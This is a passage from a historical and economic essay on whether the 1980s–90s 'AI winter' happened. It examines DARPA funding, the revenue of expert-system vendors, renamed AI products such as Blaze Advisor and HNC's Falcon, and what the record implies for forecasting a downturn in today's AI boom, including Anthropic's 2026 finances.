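Most of the programme's budget shouldn't be counted as AI spending. The first two rows of the table differ by $116 million for 1986, exactly the programme's budget, so whoever compiled the figures counted parallel computers, microchips and the computing centre at Syracuse as AI. In 1987, AI research proper received $22.9 million of the programme's $102 million. Military applications such as the self-driving vehicle should also count, at least in part, so the true figure is between the two series, probably closer to the lower one.

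The Pentagon's own figures support this. *Funding for Critical Technologies* (Air Force Magazine, 1991) reproduced a Defense Department table that put spending on "machine intelligence and robotics" at $551 million for 1987–91. That included $162 million for 1991, though the department had requested only $116 million for that year. Spending over the previous four years averaged about $97 million a year. By the department's own definition, its AI budget was therefore much higher in 1991 than in the years when Schwartz was cutting DARPA's.

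One reason is that other federal agencies besides DARPA's computing office funded AI research. The office's $16 million cut equaled about a tenth of all federal spending on AI research outside Strategic Computing. Between 1984 and 1988, annual AI research spending rose from $17 million to $45 million at agencies outside the Defense Department, and from $11 million to $42 million in the parts of the Defense Department outside DARPA.

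Some projects also left DARPA's computing office without ending. The army was due to take over a battle-planning system by 1990, and an expert system for fighter pilots moved to another part of DARPA with a different type of funding. Anyone who looked only at the computing office's AI budget would have seen both projects disappear.

Prices rose by about 11 percent between 1990 and 1993, so a flat total of $200 million bought roughly a tenth less by the end of that period. This may explain why the Commerce assessment reports a steady total in one place and says in another that defence cuts had reduced AI research overall. Its officials also had a reason to emphasise the losses, because they wanted the government to keep paying.

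The Pentagon expected the decline to continue. It planned to request $146 million for machine intelligence and robotics in 1992 and $143 million in 1997, which would have been a cut of about 14 percent after adjusting for the inflation that followed. Over the same period it planned to double its requests for high-performance computing, from $172 million to $350 million. Funding for basic AI research seems to have fallen more. The National Research Council reports that DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for basic work on AI among other things, fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996. The sharpest cut in basic research may therefore have come when, according to most histories, the winter was ending.

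These totals leave out most of what companies spent in their own laboratories, so a boom or collapse there would hardly change them. The Commerce officials could not measure this spending and guessed that it was $50–100 million a year. The number of AI-related patents issued in the United States each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, a rough hint that company research was growing. Most of the owners were private firms, led by IBM and Hitachi. However, the Patent Office also changed its rules to make algorithms easier to patent, so the research behind the patents must have grown much less than ninefold.

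### Teaching, conferences and other countries

Universities were making AI a more regular part of their teaching while DARPA was cutting AI funding. The ACM's 1968 model curriculum had one AI course, an advanced option. In 1988 an ACM task force named AI and robotics as one of the nine core areas of computer science, and the 1991 curriculum included it among ten subjects that every student should cover, according to Haigh. It got only nine hours of lectures, the same as databases. Committees take years to change a curriculum, so part of this growth may be a delayed effect of the boom. But a department that has hired someone to teach AI usually keeps them for a long time, even if DARPA cuts its funding.

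Conference attendance is harder to interpret for the 1980s than for 1977, because by 1984 the convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was partly a trade show. If attendance fell after 1987, some of those who stopped coming would be researchers without travel money, but many would be salespeople and recruiters. A fall would therefore mostly duplicate the evidence in the vendors' accounts. SIGART's membership is not a useful measure for these years either, because AAAI gradually replaced SIGART as the centre of the field.

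The American and British record also leaves out countries where AI was doing well. In South Korea, publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, though Haigh mentions this only briefly and gives no amounts. The Commerce assessment adds that Japan had recently begun a ten-year programme covering neural systems and massively parallel computers. Several European governments were jointly sponsoring AI research through the ESPRIT programme. Without totals for these countries, we can't establish either that AI research was growing worldwide or that the winter was worldwide.

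### Did defence cuts sink the vendors?

There is a reasonable case that federal research money supported the commercial AI market. The National Research Council says that Strategic Computing attracted a great deal of venture capital and that the Lisp machine market was "clearly tied" to the program. DARPA bought about 100 Lisp machines for its researchers, 83 of them from Symbolics, at discounts of around 35 percent or more. It also paid IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to develop better shells. If laboratories and defence contractors spent even a tenth of the $274 million in federal AI money in 1988 on vendors' software, that would have been about $27 million, more than a quarter of merchant revenue.

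The dates don't fit, though. The table sets the budgets beside what happened to the vendors.

| Year | Defence money for AI | AI vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Strategic Computing grows to $116m, less than planned | Symbolics loses $18.1m in one quarter |
| 1987 | $102m; Schwartz takes over late in the year | LMI goes bankrupt; leading software firms cut staff |
| 1988 | $132m, the programme's peak | Teknowledge loses $10m |
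| 1989 | DARPA's AI and robotics budget is a third below its 1987 level | US sales of expert-system tools grow by 19 to 27 percent |
| 1990 | Strategic Computing falls below $100m | Surveyed vendors make a profit, their only one in 1989–92 |
| 1991–93 | Much of the basic AI budget returns; Strategic Computing ends | Losses return; Symbolics goes bankrupt |

The vendors had their worst years while government spending was highest, and their best year after DARPA's deepest cuts. The cuts probably took time to affect vendors, since researchers go on spending a grant after the budget that funded it has shrunk. But that delay would put the effect in 1990 or later, which makes it even harder to blame the cuts for the vendors' troubles in 1987.

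DARPA's purchases were also too small to sustain the hardware makers. Roland and Shiman put the machine-buying programme at more than $8 million by the end of 1985. Even if Symbolics had received $8 million in a single year, that would have been only about 8 percent of its product sales in fiscal 1986. DARPA's researchers were also free to choose their machines. In February 1986 the programme bought 23 Sun workstations, and by June it had 45 on order. So these researchers gave up Lisp machines for the same reason as commercial customers, in a year when Strategic Computing's budget was rising.

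Software vendors depended on DARPA to very different degrees. IntelliCorp's two main awards totalled about $4 million over roughly six years, while its revenue in 1989 alone was $22 million. Teknowledge relied on DARPA more: in October 1986 its programme manager asked for $5.4 million to continue its work for two more years, and the average of $2.7 million a year would have been nearly a fifth of the company's 1988 revenue. Teknowledge closed its research division when the contract ended, but its $10 million loss came before that.

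Roland and Shiman think the influence ran mainly in the other direction. In their history, the backlash against AI that Schwartz brought to DARPA began in the commercial AI business, where Lisp machine sales had collapsed and startups were failing to deliver products as fast as their investors expected. Schwartz already had doubts about AI, but the vendors' troubles made it much easier for him to act on them.

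Commercial and military customers had also tried similar products and found similar faults. DARPA had paid Teknowledge for ABE, an ambitious system for building expert systems out of separate parts. It arrived late and without some of the promised capabilities. Teknowledge could not sell it commercially or produce a version that worked for DARPA's own applications. The simplest explanation is that ABE wasn't good enough, since neither a cut in government funding nor a weak commercial market can explain both failures.

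Defence money may have made the commercial failure worse in another way. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted the company's expert systems in C. DARPA's second contract did not cover translating ABE from Lisp, so Teknowledge had to find the money elsewhere. A vendor with a large research contract could easily spend several years building what DARPA wanted while its other customers asked for something simpler.

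In the early 1990s military cuts began to hurt sales directly. Many vendors told the Commerce officials that their defence sales had already fallen, in some cases sharply, and Carnegie Group lost two-fifths of its revenue to the cuts in 1992. Others expected little effect. But total merchant revenue was apparently growing quickly in these years. Suppose defence customers bought $30 million of the $100 million that vendors sold in 1988, and only $20 million of the $200 million they sold in 1993. Civilian sales would then have risen from $70 million to $180 million, so AI's ordinary commercial market would have grown faster than the doubling of total sales suggests.

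## Products and techniques that changed their names: what should count as AI revenue

The Commerce Department estimated merchant AI sales in 1993 at slightly over $200 million. To make the estimate, its officials had to identify AI companies, and by then many vendors had good reasons not to present themselves as such. If sales had moved to products with other names, as the continuity claim holds, the estimate was too low.

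### How far the name fell

Use of the name "artificial intelligence" did fall. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh used Google's Ngram Viewer to chart how often the phrase appeared in a large collection of books. It became steadily more common in the 1970s and shot up in the 1980s. By the late 1980s "expert systems" was just as common. Both then declined steeply, "expert systems" faster. In 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling.

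These dates don't match the vendors' fortunes very well. Expert-system companies did very badly in 1987 and 1988, when the phrase was near its peak. Its use fell steeply in the 1990s, although merchant AI revenue was apparently rising in the first few years of that decade. Books take a year or two to write and publish, which explains part of the mismatch but not a decline that went on until 2010.

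Word counts are a reasonable measure of interest in AI under that name, but a poor measure of sales. Suppose a bank's 1988 manual calls its loan program an expert system, and the 1998 edition calls the same program a business-rules application. The term "expert system" has become rarer even though the bank still runs the same software. A matching rise in "business rules" would be weak evidence of renaming, because that phrase also covers ordinary company policies that programmers had been writing into their code for decades.

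Even during the boom, people often described expert systems without using the term. Senator found that in 1983 the main American AI conference accepted 19 application papers in its Expert Systems category, but only six had "expert" in the title. The next year, two out of six did.

Attendance figures for AI conferences have a similar problem. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that attendance dropped sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. But researchers were also spreading out from two general conferences to about a dozen specialised ones, on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. Some of those who stopped attending the AI conferences may have gone to the specialised ones instead.

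### Why vendors dropped the label

In 1988 Johnson and colleagues described an "AI turn off" among potential customers, who had heard too many exaggerated promises. Vendors responded by presenting their products as practical tools for developing software faster. Some, including the Lisp supplier Lucid, avoided the terms "AI" and "expert systems".

Investors gave companies another reason to avoid the term "AI". Phillips writes that most financiers avoided AI companies in the early 1990s. Ascent Technology, which made scheduling software for airlines, may have put off venture capitalists because one of its founders, Patrick Winston, ran MIT's AI laboratory. Researchers looking for grants had the same problem, and according to Senator, research proposals in an AI winter replace the term with others such as "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization".

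The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* concluded that AI had to some extent "lost identity as a distinct product in the marketplace" because vendors were building it into larger software packages. Department officials proposed a new name, the "Knowledge Automation Industry".

The mainframe vendors gradually changed how they described their products. When AICorp and Aion announced their merger in 1992, they still called their main tools "knowledge base system products". But they presented Aion's tool as a way to automate business processes, and said that AICorp's would move towards the market for high-level programming languages. Phillips found that by 1999 the new owner was selling Aion as a tool for developing business rules.

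Lucid avoided the AI label but later closed anyway. So a vendor's change of vocabulary isn't evidence of hidden growth unless its accounts show growth.

### Neuron Data: from expert systems to business rules

Neuron Data, later renamed Blaze Software, is the best documented case because it went public and had to publish its accounts. Its first product, Nexpert, came out in December 1986. Blaze Software's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2000), the prospectus for the share sale, describes Nexpert as "a rules-based expert system development and execution tool". The company renamed this product Elements Expert and then Blaze Expert. In June 1997 it released Blaze Advisor, a successor written in Java, and in August 1999 it took the name Blaze Software. By then it was selling "infrastructure software" that helped companies tailor their websites and call centres to each customer.

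Blaze Advisor was still a shell in all but name. The biggest change was in where the rules came from. An invented business rule might read:

> IF the customer has spent more than $1,000 this year AND the order is over $50, THEN offer free delivery.

A company can decide on this rule itself, without interviewing a specialist to discover it. The manager who set the rule can also change it later, so the company has less need of the knowledge engineers who made expert systems so expensive to maintain. This was still a selling point years later, when Fair Isaac owned the product. Ken Molay, Fair Isaac's director of strategic marketing, said in ADTmag's *New trails for Blaze Advisor 5.0* (2003) that non-technical users could update rules without writing code. The vendor had relabelled the technique, but it had also found an easier use for it.

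The accounts separate the rules products from the company's other business. Fiscal years end in March.

| Fiscal year | Rules: licences | Rules: services | Rules: total | Interface tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $3.3m | $0.3m | $3.6m | $21.9m |
| 1998 | $3.6m | $0.8m | $4.4m | $18.3m |
| 1999 | $3.7m | $5.3m | $9.1m | $9.1m |
| 2000 | $8.5m | $9.7m | $18.2m | not given |

Neuron Data introduced Open Interface in 1991 because customers wanted better user interfaces. The product helped programmers build windows and menus that worked on different kinds of computer, and it had nothing to do with AI. Phillips correctly lists Neuron Data among the few companies that survived the "AI wreckage" of the late 1980s, but by fiscal 1997 it was earning 86 percent of its revenue from interface tools. Most of its sales that year should therefore not count as AI revenue.

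Blaze Software's rules revenue more than doubled in fiscal 1999, but licence sales rose by only 5 percent. The company attributed the increase mainly to one customer that needed more on-site services, training and maintenance for the old expert-system tool. That can't be the whole explanation, because Blaze's largest customer, Unisys, accounted for less than $1.8 million, or 19.4 percent of revenue, while rules revenue rose by $4.7 million.

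The company told Tech Monitor that its web personalisation revenue had grown from zero at the end of 1997 to $16 million. That is well above the $9.1 million that all its rules products earned in fiscal 1999, so it may have been an annual rate or a forecast. An analyst who looked only at the $16 million would have recorded a new web business and missed that the company had been selling rule engines since 1986.

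In September 2000 the software company Brokat bought Blaze Software in a deal valued in the accounts at about $526 million. Less than a year later Brokat was running out of money and sold the business to HNC Software for about $18.5 million, according to Blaze's later accounts. The dot-com crash had cut Blaze's value by 96 percent, even though its revenue in the first half of 2001 was 10 percent higher than a year earlier.

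None of these accounts reports revenue from rules products separately for any period before April 1996. They show that a renamed expert-system product found a growing market in the late 1990s, but not that Nexpert's sales grew between 1987 and 1995.

### HNC Software: neural networks for card fraud

HNC, which bought Blaze, had a different connection with AI. Two of its founders became interested in neural networks at the engineering company TRW in the mid-1980s, and started HNC in 1986. In Fair Isaac's *HNC Software Webcast* (2002), a transcript from the time of the HNC takeover, a company speaker recalled that the founders had looked for commercial uses for "this early artificial intelligence work". In 1992 they found one in credit-card fraud.

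HNC's product, Falcon, scores each transaction for the likelihood of fraud before the bank approves it. A neural network can learn to do this by adjusting a large set of numerical weights until its scores match the known outcomes of past transactions as closely as possible. Suppose a card normally used for groceries in Ohio is used to buy three televisions in Florida within an hour. Even without a rule about televisions, the network may have learned that purchases so far from a customer's normal pattern are often fraudulent. By 2002 HNC's system covered more than 400 million cards.

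Neural networks were central to Falcon, but HNC Software didn't sell it as AI. In 1998 the company described its business as "predictive software solutions", which combined neural networks with customer profiles and traditional statistical modelling.

Whether Falcon's sales were AI revenue depended on whether neural networks counted as AI. The proposal for the Dartmouth summer school that launched AI in the 1950s listed neural networks among its topics, but by the early 1980s most AI researchers had excluded them from the field. Haigh found that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, and the researchers who kept working on them were more likely to call the subject machine learning or pattern recognition. In 1994, however, Commerce Department officials counted neural networks as AI. A historian would therefore include HNC's Falcon when following the Commerce Department,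 but not when following Rich's textbook.

The choice of what to count as AI revenue matters because the neural-network business started small. The Commerce assessment put the 1993 revenue of all neural-network vendors at about $26 million. If banks paid HNC a hypothetical ten cents per card each year, 400 million cards would bring that one company $40 million from its fraud products alone. By the end of 2000, HNC had extended its fraud detection from credit cards to cheques, medical insurance and telephone networks.

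HNC Software's total sales would still be a bad measure of its AI revenue. The product names it listed in 1998 include the Retek Merchandising System and other software for retailers, and a program that tracks a shop's stock isn't AI just because the company that owns it also sells neural networks.

### Trilogy and i2: configuration and planning

Joe Liemandt and several other Stanford students founded Trilogy in 1990, in the middle of the supposed winter. They had learned about AI from Edward Feigenbaum and others there. Their software helped sales staff put together complicated orders, and Phillips compares it to a general-purpose XCON. It combined if-then rules with constraints, which are conditions that any valid order must meet. A constraint might be that a computer with four disk drives needs a power supply of at least 300 watts.

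Trilogy's first major deal, with Hewlett-Packard, was worth $3.5 million. Boeing and Silicon Graphics soon became customers. Hewlett-Packard was buying software for the kind of work that DEC had done internally with XCON, which turned that work into merchant revenue. Some growth in AI sales may therefore come from work that companies would once have done themselves. By 1999 Trilogy had more than 800 employees, but as a private company it did not have to publish its revenue.

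Sanjiv Sidhu founded i2 Technologies in 1988 after working in Texas Instruments' AI laboratory. Its Rhythm software planned factory production. Given a set of orders, machines and parts, it looked for a schedule that would meet the delivery dates without, for example, using one machine for two jobs at once. Tech Monitor reported that i2's revenue grew by 69 percent in 1998 to $361.9 million. That was about 80 percent more than all the AI vendors in North America had sold in 1993.

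Phillips calls i2 "a modern-day expert systems company". The founder's old job is some evidence for this. Another piece of evidence is that in 1995 i2 added steel-scheduling technology from Carnegie Group, a leading expert-system vendor, to its product Rhythm. But scheduling is also a standard problem in operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources, which has its own history outside AI. In an annual report filed in 2002, *Form 10-K*, i2 described its products in terms of "advanced planning, optimization and execution", most of which could also be called operations research.

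i2's figures after 1998 need caution as well. An audit led it to cut its reported revenue by $131 million for 1999, $477 million for 2000 and $138 million for 2001, and to raise it by $386 million for 2002, according to eWEEK. Some of its sales also came from companies it had bought, such as the Canadian logistics firm that i2 Technologies acquired in April 1998.

i2 was so large that how much of its revenue counts as AI can determine whether the whole market grew. Suppose all other merchant AI sales stayed at $200 million a year from 1993 to 1998, and i2's sales in 1993 were too small to matter. The market then grew by 23 percent a year if all of i2's revenue counts, by about 3 percent a year, barely more than inflation, if a tenth counts, and not at all if none does.

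### Three ways to count the same sales

Blaze is a better test of counting rules than i2, because its accounts separate the relevant products and nobody disputes where the technique came from. The simplest rule is to count only revenue from products the company sells as AI. A second is to count all revenue from products that depend on an AI technique, whatever their name. A third is to count only a share of that revenue, based on an estimate of how much of the product's value comes from the technique.

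The table applies these rules to Blaze's rules business, on the assumption that customers in fiscal 1997 still saw the old tool as an expert system and that by fiscal 2000 the company was selling almost nothing under that description. The percentages under the third rule are invented, except in the last row, which counts licences as the technique's share and leaves out services.

| Counting rule | Fiscal 1997 | Fiscal 2000 | Growth per year |
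|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the company sells as AI | $3.6m | almost nothing | disappears |
| All revenue from rules products | $3.6m | $18.2m | 71% |
| A constant share of one half | $1.8m | $9.1m | 71% |
| A share that falls from 80% to 20% | $2.9m | $3.6m | 8% |
| Licences only | $3.3m | $8.5m | 37% |

The same sales can therefore look like a collapse, slow growth or a boom, depending mainly on how the share counted as AI changes over time. Counting a constant share, whether 10 percent or 90 percent, makes the business look smaller but leaves its growth rate the same. AI revenue grows more slowly than total sales only if the technique becomes a smaller part of what customers are paying for. That probably happened at Blaze to some extent, since a bare shell is mostly an inference engine, while a system for a large website also needs connections to databases, call centres and other software.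 But a fall from 80 to 20 percent seems too steep, because customers were still buying the product mainly to run rules.

The second rule is the best one for Blaze because it counts services, as estimates from the boom did. Services made up 59 percent of Blaze's rules revenue in fiscal 1999, the same as their share of the AI market in INPUT's estimate for 1985. Counting consulting as AI in 1985 but not in 1999 would create an artificial decline.

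The second rule overstates AI revenue when AI is a minor component of a product. In 1987, Ascent Technology worked with Continental Airlines to develop a system for assigning aircraft to gates, a use of AI that Brooks later mentioned. According to Phillips, the system had a small expert-system component and a "huge systems integration component". If its whole price were counted as AI revenue, most of that revenue would be for connecting computers. The third rule is right in principle here, but it requires someone to work out the AI percentage, and neither the vendor nor the customer had any reason to do so.

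### Relabelling, absorption and replacement

Neuron Data renamed Nexpert but kept selling it as a separate product with its own price. When a company relabels a product this way, an analyst with its accounts can add the revenue back to the AI total.

AI revenue is harder to count when a technique is absorbed into another product. Johnson and colleagues reported that pessimists in 1988 expected expert systems to survive only as an optional extra in ordinary programming languages. The pessimists were partly right, since Oracle and other database makers did add rule processing to their products. A warehouse could use such a feature to reorder a part whenever stock fell below 20. But customers bought Oracle's software to store and search their data, and many would have paid the same price without the rules. The revenue attributable to the technique may therefore have been close to zero, even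 though it was more widely available than ever.

In other cases, a different method took over the job. DARPA had treated speech recognition as part of AI in the 1970s, and many AI researchers thought a computer would need extensive knowledge of language and the world to understand speech. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used statistics instead. Their program learned from a large collection of text how likely each word was to follow another, and used those probabilities to guess what the speaker had said. IBM didn't consider this work AI, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. By about 1992, statistical methods had also replaced hand-written rules in most research on parsing sentences. By the end of the decade, people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer.

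Sales of that software are evidence that customers wanted computers to recognise speech, but not that the AI techniques of the 1980s had kept their market, because a rival method had displaced those techniques. A historian who defines AI by its tasks would include dictation programs, while one who defines it by its techniques would leave out at least the statistical ones. The Commerce Department's officials defined this part of the market by task, and included speech recognition in their $64 million for natural language systems without separating the methods. Their 1993 total may therefore include some sales of products that had replaced AI as its researchers understood it in 1985.

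### Could any evidence count as a winter?

A serious objection to the continuity claim is that if every successful program with some AI ancestry counts as AI, no fall in sales could ever show that a winter had happened. The Commerce assessment credits AI research of the 1960s and 1970s with windowing, spreadsheets, e-mail and spell-checkers. By that standard, much of the software on an office computer in 1993 was AI, and every maker of shells and Lisp machines could have gone bankrupt without visibly changing total AI revenue. Kurzweil's description of AI as embedded in every industry has the same weakness, because it sets no limit on what counts as AI.

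The standard account can be just as hard to disprove. People in the industry told Phillips that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded. If successful products lose the name, the products that keep it will be disproportionately failures, and anyone who counts only those will see a winter even when the techniques are selling well.

A defender of the continuity claim can reply that ancestry should be checked case by case. A later product should count only if it is the same product under a new name or uses the same technique for a similar job. Its revenue should also be on record. A shared founder or university isn't enough. The claim fails this test in some cases. Lucid switched programming languages and still closed. Dictation software did the job that AI researchers had hoped to do, but with a method from outside their field. Neuron Data passes for the late 1990s, and Trilogy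 would probably pass if it had published its revenue.

This reply shows that the claim can be tested, but not that it is true. Neuron Data, HNC, Trilogy and i2 all did well enough for someone to trace their origins, and nobody looks for the successors of a product that disappeared. A fair test would begin with everything AI vendors were selling in 1987, including the products of the four leading expert-system firms, and follow the revenue of each product under whatever name it later had. Gill did something similar for systems in use, but nobody seems to have done it for sales.

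The argument that renamed products made up for the AI industry's losses is most convincing where the least money is involved. Blaze Advisor clearly descends from Nexpert, but Blaze's rules business had revenue of only $18.2 million in fiscal 2000. i2 had twenty times as much in 1998, though its connection with AI is much weaker. Symbolics' annual product sales alone fell by $46 million between fiscal 1986 and 1988, so the argument depends on counting companies of i2's size, whose connections with AI are the most doubtful.

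The timing of these companies' sales also makes them weak evidence that AI sold under other names kept the market growing through the winter. HNC, i2 and Trilogy all started between 1986 and 1990, so people with AI training were still founding companies around the time of the slump. But Falcon reached the market only in 1992, and the large revenues on record for i2 and Blaze come from 1997 and later. These sales are good evidence that some AI techniques sold well after the winter.

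## What the record implies for predicting a future downturn

People who expect the current AI boom to end badly often point out that earlier ones did. That argument depends on how many booms and busts there were, which historians dispute. Senator, who compares today's boom with the one in expert systems, accepts both winters, while Haigh accepts only the later one. If the strongest version of the continuity claim is right, AI has never had a commercial winter.

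### One or two cases

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases. It starts with every probability from 0 to 100 percent being equally likely. If *b* of *n* past booms ended in a bust, the estimated chance that the next one will is (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Reading of the history | Chance of a bust | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Two booms, two busts (standard account) | 75% | 29–99% |
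| One commercial boom, one bust (Haigh) | 67% | 16–99% |
| One commercial boom, no bust (strong continuity claim) | 33% | 1–84% |

The ranges matter more than the estimates, and they are wide enough to fit almost any forecast. The history therefore gives readers little reason to change their minds about whether a bust is likely.

The history is even less useful for predicting when a downturn will come. AI companies have been selling products for about 45 years, and one commercial bust in that time is compatible with a yearly chance of a bust anywhere from under 0.1 percent to about 12 percent. Adding railways, telecoms and other technology booms would give more cases, but those booms resemble AI less, and people mostly remember the ones that ended in a crash.

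### What fell first after 1986

One episode can't supply a probability, but the order in which things went wrong might still help someone recognise a downturn early.

| Measure | First clear fall | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor profit | 1986 at Symbolics; 1987 at the leading software firms | A profitable year in 1990, then more losses |
| Vendor revenue | Fiscal 1987 for Symbolics' machines; no reliable total for software in 1987–88 | Hardware kept falling; software grew from 1988 |
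| Research funding | Between 1987 and 1989, at DARPA's computing office | Much of the basic AI budget returned in 1991 |
| Use of the name "AI" | After the late 1980s | Still falling in 2010 |
| Operational use | No clear date | Rising in banks in 1988; uncertain after 1990 |

Anyone watching research budgets would have had no warning of the downturn. Total federal spending on AI, including Strategic Computing, was still growing in 1988, two years after Symbolics began losing money. Books gave no warning either, since the phrase "artificial intelligence" was appearing in them about as often as it ever would.

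Losses alone would also have been a poor warning. IntelliCorp and Carnegie Group lost money during the boom, so a loss in 1986 did not show that the year was unusually bad. Falling hardware sales at the largest AI company were a better signal, although sales fell mostly because customers were moving to cheaper machines.

Part of this order may come from how often people measured each thing. Listed companies report every quarter, agencies set budgets once a year, and nobody regularly counted working expert systems. If banks had started abandoning their systems in 1987, it might have taken years for anyone to notice.

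Researchers' interests had shifted by 1990. According to Senator, case-based reasoning, the technique behind Inference's call-centre program, dominated that year's main American AI conference. So a vendor can benefit when researchers lose interest in one AI technique, if it switches to another early enough.

### Three kinds of downturn

A forecast of "another AI winter" could mean at least three things. In an investor downturn, people who financed AI lose money while its use keeps growing. In a demand downturn, paid use falls because customers buy less AI or stop using what they bought. In a research downturn, governments and companies spend less on AI research, whether or not sales fall.

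Commercial downturns and cuts in research funding can happen separately. In 1989, for example, American sales of expert-system tools grew while DARPA was making deep cuts to its AI research. One can also lead to the other, as when AI vendors' troubles made it easier for Jack Schwartz to justify those cuts.

Telecoms after 2000 are a good example of an investor downturn. In the late 1990s the industry built far more long-distance capacity than its customers needed. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimated that the length of fibre in American long-distance networks grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. With better equipment, each fibre could carry about a hundred times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold.

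The figure is only fourfold because the internet, whose traffic was doubling every year, took up about 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Private data lines took up 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, while voice calls took up the other 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent. Four years at those rates gives almost exactly a fourfold increase in total.

The industry had been planning for the kind of growth that an executive at UUNET, a large internet carrier, described in September 2000. The executive said that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would mean it had grown about a millionfold.

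May (2002), in *A Revolution That Has Yet to Occur*, counted more than 60 telecom bankruptcies in the two years to October 2002. That month Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, put the losses at nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion of market value (Powell 2002, *Remarks of Michael K. Powell*). Yet traffic on American internet backbones quadrupled during the crash, by Odlyzko's estimates, from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month in December 2000 to 80,000–140,000 in December 2002.

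The networks mostly kept running under their bankrupt owners. Powell told a Senate committee in 2002 that WorldCom's bankruptcy, then the largest in history, had not caused a crisis in service, AP reported.

The carriers failed even as traffic grew, because the price of carrying it was so low. Odlyzko calculated that all American backbone traffic would cost only about $2 billion a year at 2002 prices. Someone who had correctly predicted the growth of the internet could still have lost everything by investing in the companies that carried its traffic.

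In *After the Telecommunications Bubble*, a paper for the OECD, Lenain and Paltridge called the bubble's damage to the wider economy "relatively small". An AI downturn may do more damage. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist quoted by Columbia Business School, said of the United States in 2026, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

### Senator's three endings

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, inflated expectations fail, research money dries up, companies shut down pilot projects, and articles appear about why the technology failed. In realism, the boom deflates slowly, and people learn what the technology does well and use it as part of larger systems. In an explosion, the expectations prove justified and the technology transforms the world. Senator hopes for realism this time and thinks it is by far the most likely outcome.

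Senator classes expert systems as a case of disillusionment, which fits Symbolics and Teknowledge well enough. But American Express came to treat its expert systems as ordinary software, and Oracle added rules to its database. Both outcomes are very close to what Senator means by realism. The internet, Senator's example of an explosion, went through the telecoms crash as it grew. One technology can therefore have more than one of these endings, and the people who fund it may not get their money back even if it ends in an explosion.

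The comparison between expert systems and large language models is weakest on cost. Each new expert system needed its own round of interviews with experts, whereas a single language model, trained on an enormous amount of text, can draft a contract or repair a program. Customers still have to connect the model to their own data and check its work, but they don't have to hire a knowledge engineer to teach it the basics of each subject.

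Both booms relied on specialised hardware, but its makers are in different positions. Makers of Lisp machines lost because general-purpose chip makers had far more customers and money for research, whereas in the current boom the specialist, Nvidia, has both. Cheap models are a closer parallel to the Sun workstations that replaced Lisp machines. *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reports that some companies are cutting costs by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These companies still use AI, just as Sun's customers did, but the most expensive vendors lose their business.

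Two of Senator's statistics are less informative than they look. One is an MIT finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. A high failure rate can coexist with valuable successes. American Express expected about half of its risky technology projects to fail and still got a system that ran for more than a decade. The MIT finding also dates from 2025, before most of the growth in sales described below.

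A survey during the largest boom in AI's history found that 78 percent of organisations were using AI for at least one function. In 1994, during a supposed winter, the Commerce Department estimated that 70–80 percent of the Fortune 500 used AI to some degree. The two surveys covered different kinds of organisation, but if the share of organisations using AI can be about the same in both periods, it can't be used to distinguish a winter from a boom.

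Asking which stage of a cycle AI has reached doesn't help much either. In 2025, Senator placed generative AI just before the "peak of inflated expectations" in a model from the research firm Gartner. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) placed AI in the stage after the peak, the "Trough of Disillusionment", but forecast in the same announcement that AI spending would grow by 44 percent that year.

### Anthropic's revenue and its commitments

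Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Even allowing for inflation, the company took in as much every two and a half days as all North American AI vendors did in all of 1993.

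Revenue growth had slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, growth would have been about 52 percent, so paid use was growing faster than revenue.

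Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity. The quarter's expenses also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

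Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, its revenue would take about 13 years to add up to that much. The table shows how that time varies with growth, assuming that revenue changes by the same percentage every quarter.

| Change in revenue each quarter | Revenue in the next 12 months | Time for total revenue to reach $895bn |
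|---|---|---|
| +47% | $195bn | just under 2 years |
| +20% | $109bn | about 3 years |
| +10% | $87bn | about 4½ years |
| No change | $68bn | about 13 years |
| −2% | $65bn | never; the total levels off at about $830bn |

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this money is due in the next 12 months. That is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for the period would be if revenue stopped growing, but only about a third of what it would be if revenue grew 47 percent a quarter. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects a further $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside the stated total, which would raise the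 13 years to between 15 and 16.

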